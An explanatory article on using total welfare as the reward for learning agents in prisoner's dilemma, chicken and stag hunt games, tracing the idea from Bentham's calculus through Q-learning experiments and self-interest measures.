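# Utilitarian rewards for artificial agents: total welfare as the learning objective in social dilemmas

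## Bentham's principle and its translation into a reward

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that an act is right when it produces the greatest total utility for everyone it affects. Machine-learning researchers have turned this theory into a training signal for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and adjust their behaviour according to the numerical rewards they receive. An agent in a simulated game normally learns from its own score, but a utilitarian agent learns from the sum of everyone's scores. Most experiments use social dilemmas because in these games each agent can raise its own score by acting in a way that lowers the total. The experiments test whether agents that learn from the total also achieve a high total.

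### Bentham's arithmetic

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of utilitarianism in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. The opening chapter defines the principle of utility as approving or disapproving of every action according to its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of the party whose interest is in question. That party may be an individual or a community, and the action may be a private act or a government measure. Bentham's account of the community matters most for later encodings. He calls the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", so the group has no separate good to add to the total.

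Chapter 4 explains how to do the counting. For a single person, the weight of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (nearness in time). Anyone judging an act must also consider fecundity (the chance that a pleasure brings further pleasures, or a pain further pains) and purity (the chance that it does not bring the opposite). Where the act affects several people, Bentham adds extent, the number of persons affected. His mnemonic verse in a footnote ties extent to public ends with the line "If it be public, wide let them extend", where "them" refers to pleasures.

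Bentham then takes one person at a time, starting with someone whom the act affects most immediately. He adds up the value of every pleasure the act seems to produce for that person, both at first and later, and subtracts the value of the pains, counted the same way. He repeats this for each other person concerned, then compares the sum of the positive balances with the sum of the negative ones. Suppose a landowner opens a footpath across a field. One walker gets pleasures worth 6 and pains worth 1, a second walker gets pleasures worth 3 and no pains, and the farmer gets pleasures worth 1 and pains worth 5. The balances are +5, +3 and −4, so the act has a good general tendency of +4. These numbers are invented, and the chapter gives no unit of measurement. Bentham wanted people to keep the full calculation in view and come as near to it as they could, but he did not expect them to carry it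 out before every moral judgement.

In his first chapter, Bentham says an action conforms to the principle when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to reduce it. The footpath meets this standard at +4 even if a different route would have yielded +7. Later writers usually require the best act available, and learning algorithms need this stricter form because they search for a maximum.

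### From calculation to learning

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote an early program, JEREMY, that carries out the calculation more or less as it stands. They presented the work in a 2005 paper, *Towards Machine Ethics*, at a machine ethics symposium held by the artificial intelligence association AAAI. The symposium also included a paper on "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (AAAI, 2005). *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version of the theory that judges each act separately and counts only pleasure and displeasure. For every possible action and every person affected, the user roughly estimates how pleasant the result would be and how likely it is. JEREMY converts the first estimate to a score from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable)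 and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two, and adds the products over all the people.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that affect Ann and Ben. The first is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable for Ann (2 × 0.5 = 1.0) and very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Ben (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), a total of 0.2. The second is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for each of them (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), a total of 1.0. JEREMY recommends the second, and if actions tie, it lists them all. Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same information, since it does the arithmetic strictly, can be impartial and can consider every action. But they abandoned the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights when these raise the total, and they moved to a system of several duties that can override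 one another.

JEREMY neither acts nor learns. A person has to foresee the consequences and type them in. Reinforcement learning hands that part of the job to the agent, which finds out what its actions lead to by trying them. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, describes the basic arrangement: an agent makes decisions in an environment and receives rewards and punishments as their outcomes. At each step the agent observes a state, which is its current situation, and picks an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

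r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, works through a small case. A corridor has three cells, and entering the right-hand one earns a reward of 1. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was; γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go right everywhere. Under it the middle cell is worth about 0.98 and the left-hand cell about 0.86, because from further away the reward comes later and a failed step delays it again. A learning agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a common method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.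 After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected.

Reinforcement learning leaves open what the reward should be, which makes it attractive for ethics. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed it as a general framework for the subject in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. Their idealised agent cannot observe the one true ethical utility function and must infer it from indirect evidence while it acts. In Cake or Death, a toy problem they take from an earlier paper by Armstrong, the agent does not know whether baking a cake or killing is ethical. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns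 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else earns 0. An agent that thought both possibilities equally likely and had to choose immediately would expect 0.5 from baking and 1.5 from killing. In their framework, however, the value of an action includes the value of the information it yields, so the agent can have good reason to find out which action is ethical before choosing.

They also answer an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would tamper with its own reward signal. They argue that this applies to an agent whose goal is to observe as many reward events as possible, but not to one that knows its reward function and plans with it, because that agent would use its current function to judge any plan to change it. The reply leaves open what the function should contain. In the experiments on total welfare, the designer specifies the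 function directly, as a sum.

### Several learners and the social dilemma

Total welfare is a sum across agents, so the setting must include more than one. In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is the number one agent receives for one step. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the following payoffs, with their sum in the last column.

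| Actions | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In this game, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 2. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 3, but either could then gain 1 by switching to defection. Garrido-Merchán describes a Nash equilibrium in learning terms, as a joint policy at which one more improvement step for any single agent changes nothing.

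The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma because self-interest conflicts with the common interest. Tennant and colleagues separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator (4 instead of 3), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (1 instead of 2). Other dilemmas contain only one of these motives. An agent exploits the other when it defects and the other cooperates.

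The equilibrium check above covers a single round. Repeated play allows many more strategies, because an agent can react to what the other did before, for instance by punishing a defection. During learning, an agent can treat the others as part of its environment as long as their policies stay fixed. When the others are learning too, their policies change and the single-agent theory no longer applies. Garrido-Merchán stresses that researchers often justify using single-agent algorithms by assuming fixed policies, even though this assumption fails during training. These changing policies are one reason why experimenters run simulations instead of deriving the outcome from the payoff table.

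### The sum reward

Experimenters distinguish the payoff that comes from the game, also called the extrinsic reward, from an intrinsic reward, which the designer defines for the agent to learn from in place of the payoff or beside it. A selfish agent learns from its own payoff alone. The utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues learns from an intrinsic reward equal to the two payoffs added together. With r for payoff and R for the reward that the agent learns from,

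R_A = r_A + r_B

and for n agents

R_i = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, the same for every agent i.

This is the sum reward, and the agent maximises its expected discounted total over time. For two agents, halving the reward gives ½r_A + ½r_B and doesn't change the ranking of policies, so one can say that a utilitarian agent puts a weight of one half on its own payoff. With n agents, that weight is 1/n.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the new reward gives A more for cooperating than for defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A now gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. When both agents learn from the sum, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. They are then playing a common-payoff game, in which all agents receive the same reward. If only A learns from the sum, B still gains by defecting, and A will cooperate and lose by it.

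The reversal depends on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, defection is still the better choice for a selfish agent, and mutual cooperation is still better for both agents than mutual defection. But one agent exploiting the other now yields a total of 6 + 1 = 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so the sum reward favours exploitation. In many of the standard games, the utilitarian outcome is also the cooperative one because the experimenters chose payoffs that make it so.

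The sum is one example of a welfare function, a rule that turns the utilities of all agents into a single number to maximise. Garrido-Merchán lists it as the counterpart of utilitarian welfare in economics, alongside an egalitarian alternative that maximises the return of the worst-off agent. The two match exactly in mathematical terms, but it is less clear whether the result should be called Bentham's ethics. Tennant and colleagues describe their own agents as very simplified forms of ethical systems.

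### What changes in translation

The most obvious translation replaces happiness with payoff. The economist Ken Binmore names three questions that every utilitarian must answer: what utility is, why we should add up different people's utilities, and why anyone should maximise the sum instead of their own share. In *Jeremy Bentham*, Binmore (2011) finds that the early utilitarians had little to offer on the first two. Bentham treated his principle as an axiom that could not be proved and did not need to be. Modern economics answers the first question without referring to feelings. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's account, utility is a number that describes consistent choices between risky prospects. For example, the best outcome might be assigned a utility of 100 and the worst a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery ticket with a 75% chance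 of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so adding two people's utilities requires a further way of comparing them.

The designer of a dilemma game stipulates its payoffs, which are neither measured pleasure nor a record of choices. In doing so, the designer also settles all three of Binmore's questions. The entry in the payoff table is the utility, the code adds the entries on a common scale, and training makes the agent maximise the sum. This gives the experiments a precision that moral philosophy lacks, but "welfare" in them means whatever the table contains.

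In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff (2020) argues for a much closer link. She holds that every reinforcement learner already reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, with reward in the place of pleasure, because both choose the action that promises the most of some external good. The parallel holds for maximisation but not for aggregation, because an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises its own reward, and a being that maximises its own pleasure is an egoist. In one of Roff's examples, a person jumps a queue because it brings them more pleasure, though if everybody did this there would be no queues. That person leaves the others in the queue out of the calculation, which Bentham's procedure forbids. The content of its reward is what brings a learning agent nearer to utilitarianism, and the sum reward supplies the missing aggregation by counting every agent's payoff equally.

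The reward counts every agent in the game equally, but "everyone affected" becomes the list of players, and anyone without a row or column in the payoff table has no weight. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects do best as a pair if both stay silent, and the victim of their crime gets no payoff. Similarly, if two programs set prices for rival shops and the sum covers only the sellers, it can reward them for keeping prices high together. A utilitarian who included the customers might reach the opposite verdict. This choice is easy to miss in a two-player matrix because nobody else exists in it, but outside such games someone has to decide whose welfare to count.

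Finally, a discounted stream of rewards replaces the verdict on a single act. Much of Bentham's list survives in some form. Intensity corresponds roughly to the size of a payoff, duration to the number of steps over which it recurs, certainty to the probabilities in the expected return, and extent to the number of terms in the sum. Fecundity and purity correspond to the later payoffs that an action leads to. Learning also means judging the policy rather than the act. Cooperating now can be the right choice because of how the other agent will respond in later rounds, even if it lowers the total in this one. When a trained agent acts, it applies the policy that the welfare calculations shaped during training, without repeating them. This fits fairly well with Bentham's remark that nobody need run the whole procedure before each judgement.

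Propinquity, or nearness in time, is the awkward item on Bentham's list. Its inclusion gives discounting some support, though Bentham names no rate. Tennant and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.90, so a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35% of the same payoff now, and one fifty rounds away for about half of one percent. A policy that yields a total of 10 at once therefore beats one that yields 12 ten rounds later, which is discounted to about 4.2. A utilitarian can object that delay should reduce a pleasure's value only insofar as it makes the pleasure less certain. The usual reasons for a discount factor below 1 have little to do with ethics and are partly mathematical. Such a factor keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and guarantees that a best policy exists in the standard single-agent setting.

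### Total and average

Bentham's procedure yields a total, because it does not divide the final balance by the number of people. Some utilitarians prefer the average. When the number of agents is fixed, the total and the average rank policies in the same order, because the average divides every policy's total by the same positive number. An experimenter with two players, or with any population fixed in advance, can therefore use either and call it utilitarian. The choice does change the scale of the reward, which may affect how a particular algorithm learns.

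Maximising total utility and maximising mean utility can favour different policies once a policy can change the number of agents. Ten agents with a utility of 5 each have a total of 50 and a mean of 5. Adding ten more with a utility of 1 each raises the total to 60 but lowers the mean to 3. An agent that maximises the total would create the additional agents if it could, while one that maximises the mean would not. Conversely, removing the ten worst-off agents from the twenty would raise the mean back to 5 but reduce the total by 10, and it would make none of the remaining agents better off.

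## Two learning agents in three dilemma games

The smallest setting for the sum reward is a game with two players and two actions, where anyone can check the outcome by hand against the payoff table. Tennant and colleagues tested the reward in three such games. They trained a utilitarian agent, a selfish agent and four agents with rewards based on other moral theories. Each kind learned against every other kind and against a copy of itself, so we can see the effect of the sum reward when the partner has a different reward.

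### The agents and the games

Both players use tabular Q-learning, and the state is the pair of actions from the previous round. There are four such pairs and two actions, so each agent learns eight values. That is enough to represent a policy that reacts to the partner, such as tit for tat, which repeats the partner's last action.

All estimates start at zero. The agent has to try both actions to improve them, so it acts at random in some rounds and takes the action with the higher estimate in the rest. The share of random moves falls linearly from 100% to zero over the 10,000 rounds of a run. The learning rate is 0.01. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times with different random seeds and starting states. The percentages below are shares of those 100 runs and describe the last round, when neither agent acts at random any more.

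The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, better known as Chicken, someone has to make a sacrifice for the group, each player would prefer the other to do it, and both get the lowest payoff if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but a hunter who doubts the other may go after a hare alone. By convention, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector.

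| Game | R | S | T | P | Total, both cooperate | Total, one defects | Total, both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have two motives for defecting, greed and fear. In the Volunteer's Dilemma the only motive is greed, since a player who faces a defector does better by cooperating (a payoff of 2 rather than 1). Fear is the only motive in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better response to a cooperator (5 rather than 4).

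Besides the selfish and utilitarian rewards, the experiment used four others:

- Deontological, after the ethics of duty: −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality: 1 − |r_A − r_B| / (r_A + r_B), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal and falls as they move apart.
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the partner does.
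- Mixed: half the equality reward, plus half a kindness reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The value of 5 is a strong signal because it is close to the largest payoff in any of the games. Only the utilitarian and equality rewards, and part of the mixed reward, depend on the payoffs.

### Who cooperated with whom

Two utilitarian agents cooperated with each other in 100% of runs in all three games, as did every other pairing of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents. None of these four ever exploited a partner.

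The selfish agent, by contrast, learned to defect against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it exploited the utilitarian agent in 100% of runs. It received a payoff of 4 per round and the utilitarian agent received 1, whereas two selfish agents received 2 each. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited the utilitarian agent and the other steady cooperators in 56–57% of runs and cooperated with them in most of the rest. In the Stag Hunt, exploitation fell to at most 43% of runs and mutual cooperation rose above 55%.

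The figures for the last two games are odd, because a partner who always cooperates ought to be easy to learn against. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish agent facing such a partner gets 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, so it should exploit every time. In the Stag Hunt it gets 4 for defecting and 5 for cooperating, so it should never exploit. Tennant and colleagues also ran the selfish agent against a fixed program that cooperates from the first round, and it did learn to exploit that program in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate with it in the Stag Hunt.

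The payoffs may explain why a learning partner makes a difference. At the start the partner is also exploring and cooperates about half the time. Against such a partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperating earns an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and defecting earns (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Early experience therefore favours neither action, and by the time the partner has settled on cooperation, there is little exploration left to correct a bad start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns an average of 3 from the start while cooperating earns 2, and the selfish agent consistently learned to defect. If this explanation is right, the 56–57% depends a good deal on the exploration schedule, and a longer run might bring it closer to 100%.

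The equality agent was the only one of the five moral agents that protected itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It defected against the selfish agent in every run because its reward is 1 for mutual defection, the same as for mutual cooperation, but only 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 when either agent exploits the other. It learns to match its partner's action, whether that is cooperation or defection, so two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs. The equality agent also exploited the steady cooperators in 15–20% of runs with 10,000 rounds because it had not finished learning. With 50,000 rounds, it settled on cooperating with them.

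### Adding the payoffs

The totals in the table explain the utilitarian agent's behaviour. An action is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma under the sum reward, cooperating gives 8 and defecting 7 if the partner cooperates, while cooperating gives 7 and defecting 2 if the partner defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant, as it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt (in the Stag Hunt, 10 against 5 if the partner cooperates and 5 against 4 if the partner defects).

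In letters, mutual cooperation totals 2R, exploitation T + S and mutual defection 2P. Cooperation is dominant under the sum reward when

2R > T + S and T + S > 2P.

Each inequality holds exactly when the partner gains more from a player's cooperation than the player gives up. The left-hand one, 2R > T + S, applies when the partner cooperates. By cooperating too, the player gives up T − R and the partner gains R − S. The right-hand one, T + S > 2P, applies when the partner defects. By cooperating anyway, the player gives up P − S and the partner gains T − P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who cooperates always gives up 1 and the partner gains 2.

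If 2R > T + S does not hold, as in the earlier variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T raised from 4 to 6, a utilitarian agent defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector. Two utilitarian agents maximize total welfare when one cooperates and the other defects, but their rewards are identical and so give no basis for choosing which of them should defect.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give a three-player example called Too Many Cooks in Prison, which they suggest reading as a choice between paying and evading tax, where the government wastes excess revenue. Total welfare is 6 if all three players cooperate, 7 if two do, 5 if one does and 0 if nobody does. Any rule that treats the players alike leaves them with three equally good outcomes and no way to choose among them.

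Suppose instead that T + S > 2P fails, as it does when S is lowered from 1 to −1 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, making the totals 6, 3 and 4. Selfish players still face the same dilemma, because each still gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does. But a utilitarian agent now cooperates with a cooperator (6 against 3) and defects against a defector (4 against 3). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and two utilitarian agents may get stuck in the worse one, as happens in some stag hunts. However, a permanent defector can't exploit a utilitarian agent in this version, because cooperating with the defector would now harm the agent more than it would benefit the defector.

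At least one of the two inequalities holds whenever R is greater than P. If both failed, T + S would be at least 2R and at most 2P, so mutual defection would be at least as good as mutual cooperation.

Researchers disagree about how much of this condition belongs in the definition of a social dilemma. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with greed or fear. This list includes the condition's first inequality but not its second, so it admits games in which the sum reward still gives an agent a reason to defect. Willis and colleagues require the total to rise whenever any player switches to cooperation, whatever the others are doing, which for two players is exactly the pair of inequalities above. They reasonably set aside games like Too Many Cooks as a dilemma mixed with a coordination problem. But their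 definition guarantees that the sum reward makes cooperation dominant in every social dilemma. An experiment restricted to such games can therefore test whether the learning algorithm finds a dominant action, but it can't show that the sum reward resolves conflicts between individual and group in general.

### Exploitation and retaliation

Tennant and colleagues describe the policies of the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents as cooperative but easy to exploit. The utilitarian agent's policy is correct under its own reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, so its exploitability isn't a failure of learning. When the selfish partner is going to defect anyway, the total is 5 if the utilitarian agent cooperates and 4 if it defects, because cooperating lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1 but raises the partner's from 2 to 4.

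Replacing one of two selfish agents with a utilitarian one therefore raises the total payoff from 4 to 5 a round. The remaining selfish agent gains 2, of which 1 comes out of the utilitarian agent's payoff. That transfer doesn't change the sum, by construction, and whether it should affect a welfare function is a question about distribution.

A defender of utilitarianism can reply that a sensible utilitarian would look further ahead, as both Bentham's calculation and the discounted return require. If the utilitarian agent punished defection by defecting, the partner might start to cooperate, and the total would be 6 instead of 5 from then on.

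This reply is worthwhile as long as the partner responds to it. One round of punishment lowers the total from 5 to 4. A lasting return to mutual cooperation adds 1 in every later round, which is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) at the time of the decision. This gain exceeds the loss of 1 when γ is greater than one half. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, the gain is 9, so punishing for one round would be worthwhile if the partner had more than one chance in nine of returning to cooperation for good. If that return were certain, up to six rounds of punishment would be worthwhile, because the gain exceeds the loss from n rounds when 0.9ⁿ is greater than one half, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 while 0.9⁷ is about 0.48.

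For other payoffs the cost of one round is T + S − 2P and the gain in each later round is 2R − (T + S). Retaliation pays when

γ > (T + S − 2P) / (2R − 2P).

In the Stag Hunt the threshold is 1/6, because a round of punishment lowers the payoff by 1 and renewed cooperation raises it by 5 a round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it's 5/6, because nobody volunteers during punishment, which lowers the payoff by 5, while the later gain is 1 a round. A discount factor of 0.9 is above all three thresholds.

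So a utilitarian may retaliate, and in these games should if retaliation works. The experiment includes a fairly direct test of whether it would have worked on the selfish learner. Tennant and colleagues also trained the selfish agent against a fixed tit-for-tat program, which copies its opponent's previous move. Against this program, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to a selfish player, and defecting throughout is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. A selfish player who understood this would cooperate, but the selfish learner defected against tit for tat in 100% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

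That result greatly weakens the reply in this setting. A retaliating utilitarian paired with this selfish learner would probably have ended with a total of 4 a round, while the one that tolerated exploitation ended with a total of 5. Punishment had so little effect partly because, with a learning rate of 0.01, a single defection moves the partner's estimate by only 1% of the difference between what it expected and what it got. The partner also has little to gain from learning not to defect, since defecting once against tit for tat and then returning to cooperation is worth 29.2, barely less than the 30 for steady cooperation. A partner that learned faster, explored for longer or reasoned about the other player might respond quite differently, so the tit-for-tat runs are weak evidence about retaliation in general.

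Even a cleverer opponent would have reason to doubt the utilitarian agent's threat to punish. Once a punishment has failed, the agent does best by going back to cooperation, since a total of 5 is still more than 4. A selfish opponent who knew the agent's reward could wait for that to happen. The agent would need a way to commit itself to punishing even after punishment stopped looking worthwhile. Another solution is to let agents leave their partners and choose new ones. Tennant and colleagues expect that utilitarian agents would then mostly cooperate, because a cooperative partner brings them a higher total.

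### How much weight on one's own payoff

An obvious thought is that a utilitarian agent could protect itself by putting a little more than one half of the weight on its own payoff. Let an agent learn from

R_A = w·r_A + (1 − w)·r_B

where w is the own-payoff weight, which runs from 1 for a selfish agent to 0 for an agent that counts only the partner's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives R whatever the weight, because both players receive R, and defecting gives wT + (1 − w)S. Against a defector, cooperating gives wS + (1 − w)T and defecting gives P. When T is greater than S, solving each comparison for w shows that cooperation is a best reply

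to a cooperator when w ≤ (R − S)/(T − S), and
to a defector when w ≤ (T − P)/(T − S).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, where R, S, T and P are 3, 1, 4 and 2, both limits are 2/3. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so it is worth doing when w × 1 is at most (1 − w) × 2. The agent can therefore put up to twice as much weight on itself as on its partner and still cooperate. Many papers use the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 instead. Cooperating still lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but raises its partner's by 3, so the limit rises to 3/4 and the agent can put up to three times as much weight on itself.

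| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Weight limit against a cooperator | Weight limit against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 1, 4, 2) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (4, 2, 5, 1) | 2/3 | none |
| Stag Hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | none | 2/3 |

"None" means cooperation is the best reply even for a selfish agent. The utilitarian weight of ½ is below every limit, so cooperation does not require full impartiality in these games.

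The limits also show that adjusting the weight does not prevent exploitation in either version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. To cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, an agent would need a weight below the first limit and above the second, but the two limits coincide here, so no such weight exists. At 0.6 the agent cooperates with everyone, and at 0.7 in the first version it defects against everyone. In the Stag Hunt, any weight between 2/3 and 1 makes the agent discriminate between cooperators and defectors. These are best replies within a single round. In repeated play an agent can also discriminate by reacting to its partner's earlier moves, but that behavior comes from its strategy and how much it values later rounds rather than from the weight.

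Willis and colleagues use the same calculation to measure how hard a dilemma is. Their players agree before the game to keep a share s of their future payoffs and to divide the rest equally among the others. With n players, player i ends up with

s·r_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (the sum of the other players' payoffs).

The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation is still dominant for all of them. Cooperating and defecting tie at this limit, so strictly the share must be slightly smaller. At s = 1/n everyone receives an equal share of the total, which has the same effect as the sum reward, so under their definition of a dilemma the level lies between 1/n and 1. A high level means an easy dilemma. The level is 3/4 for the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and 2/3 for their versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. By the limits in the table, it is also 2/3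 for all three games of Tennant and colleagues. The level stays the same if the players repeat the game a known number of times.

A second measure, the general self-interest level, drops the requirement that players share equally with everyone. It uses the transfer scheme that maximizes the smallest share of its own payoff any player keeps, while still making cooperation dominant. Willis and colleagues compare the two measures on two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector gains 1. In the first, a cooperator's gift of 3 is split equally between the other two players. In the second, the players form a ring and the whole gift goes to the next in line. Equal sharing allows each player to keep 3/5 in both games. In the ring, each player can keep 3/4 by giving the remaining quarter to the one player whose cooperation benefits them. A cooperator then gives up 3/4 of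 the 1 it would have gained by defecting and gets back a quarter of the 3 it gave away, so it breaks even. The full sum reward makes each agent weight everyone's payoff equally, including payoffs it cannot affect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the symmetrical measure to environments with many states and steps.

A designer can give an agent a utilitarian reward without anyone else's consent, but this leaves the partner's incentives unchanged, so a selfish partner can exploit the agent. These transfers change both players' incentives, and even a purely selfish player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both hand over more than a third of their payoffs. The difficulty is getting both players to agree. Willis and colleagues concede that in a game like Chicken, a player who already expects the other to cooperate has no reason to sign, because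 defecting would earn 4 and the agreement yields 3.

An older measure approaches the problem from the other side. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, leave each player's payoff whole and add a multiple α of the total. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the greatest total is a Nash equilibrium. For two players in a game where mutual cooperation has that total, nobody gains by leaving it when R + 2αR is at least T + α(T + S), so with T greater than R the level is

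α = (T − R) / (2R − T − S).

The level is 1 for the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, and 1/2 for 3, 0, 4 and 1. Roesch and colleagues give the formula as (T − R)/(2R − T), which agrees with this one when S is 0. When S is not 0, one must first subtract it from all four payoffs. Otherwise their formula gives 1/2 for the game of Tennant and colleagues, when the correct value is 1.

A player with this reward counts its own payoff 1 + α times and the partner's α times, so its own-payoff weight is (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). An α of 1 gives 2/3 and an α of 1/2 gives 3/4, the same limits as before. As α grows, the weight approaches but never reaches 1/2, its value under the sum reward. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses a variant in which the reward is (1 − α) times the player's own payoff plus α times the total. In that variant, α = 1 gives the sum reward, and the 3, 1, 4, 2 game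 needs α = 1/2.

The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium among selfish players, which is all Apt and Schäfer require. Its self-interest level is 2/3 because Willis and colleagues want cooperation to be the best choice even for a player who expects the other to defect. The experiment suggests that this stricter standard is more useful for learning agents. Selfish pairs ended in mutual defection in 36% of Stag Hunt runs, although a selfishness level of 0 implies that the game needs no intervention.

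### A reward for cooperating gives the same result

The kindness agent's reward doesn't depend on the game's payoffs. It gets 5 for choosing the action labelled "cooperate" and nothing for the other, and this would be so even if cooperating ruined both players. Yet in all three games it ended up doing what the utilitarian agent did. Tennant and colleagues report that the learning curves of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents overlap. They also found that the kindness agent did as well as the utilitarian one on total payoff, equality between the players and the payoff of the worse-off player, each summed over the run.

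The dominance condition predicts this. When the payoffs satisfy both inequalities, the sum reward ranks cooperation above defection whether the partner cooperates or defects, and the kindness reward does so by definition. An agent that learns the better action in every state will therefore learn the same policy from either reward. The mixed reward also ranks cooperation higher in both cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.2 for defecting against one, and 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting against one, so the equality half of the reward did not protect the mixed agent. In further runs against the selfish agent, the mixed agent became defensive only when the weight on equality was above 0.8.

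The two kinds of agent did learn differently. When Tennant and colleagues held exploration at 5% throughout, instead of starting it at 100%, kindness agents playing each other still learned to cooperate. Pairs of utilitarian agents settled on each of the four possible combinations of actions in about a quarter of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to early experience that the agents never overcame. The starting estimates probably contribute. Every total in the game is positive, so whichever action a utilitarian agent tries first soon looks better than the untried one, whose estimate is still zero. A kindness agent gets no reward for defecting, so it can't be misled in this way. An engineer might reasonably prefer the simpler kindness reward for this reason, but the difference has no bearing on whether the trained agent weighs anybody's welfare.

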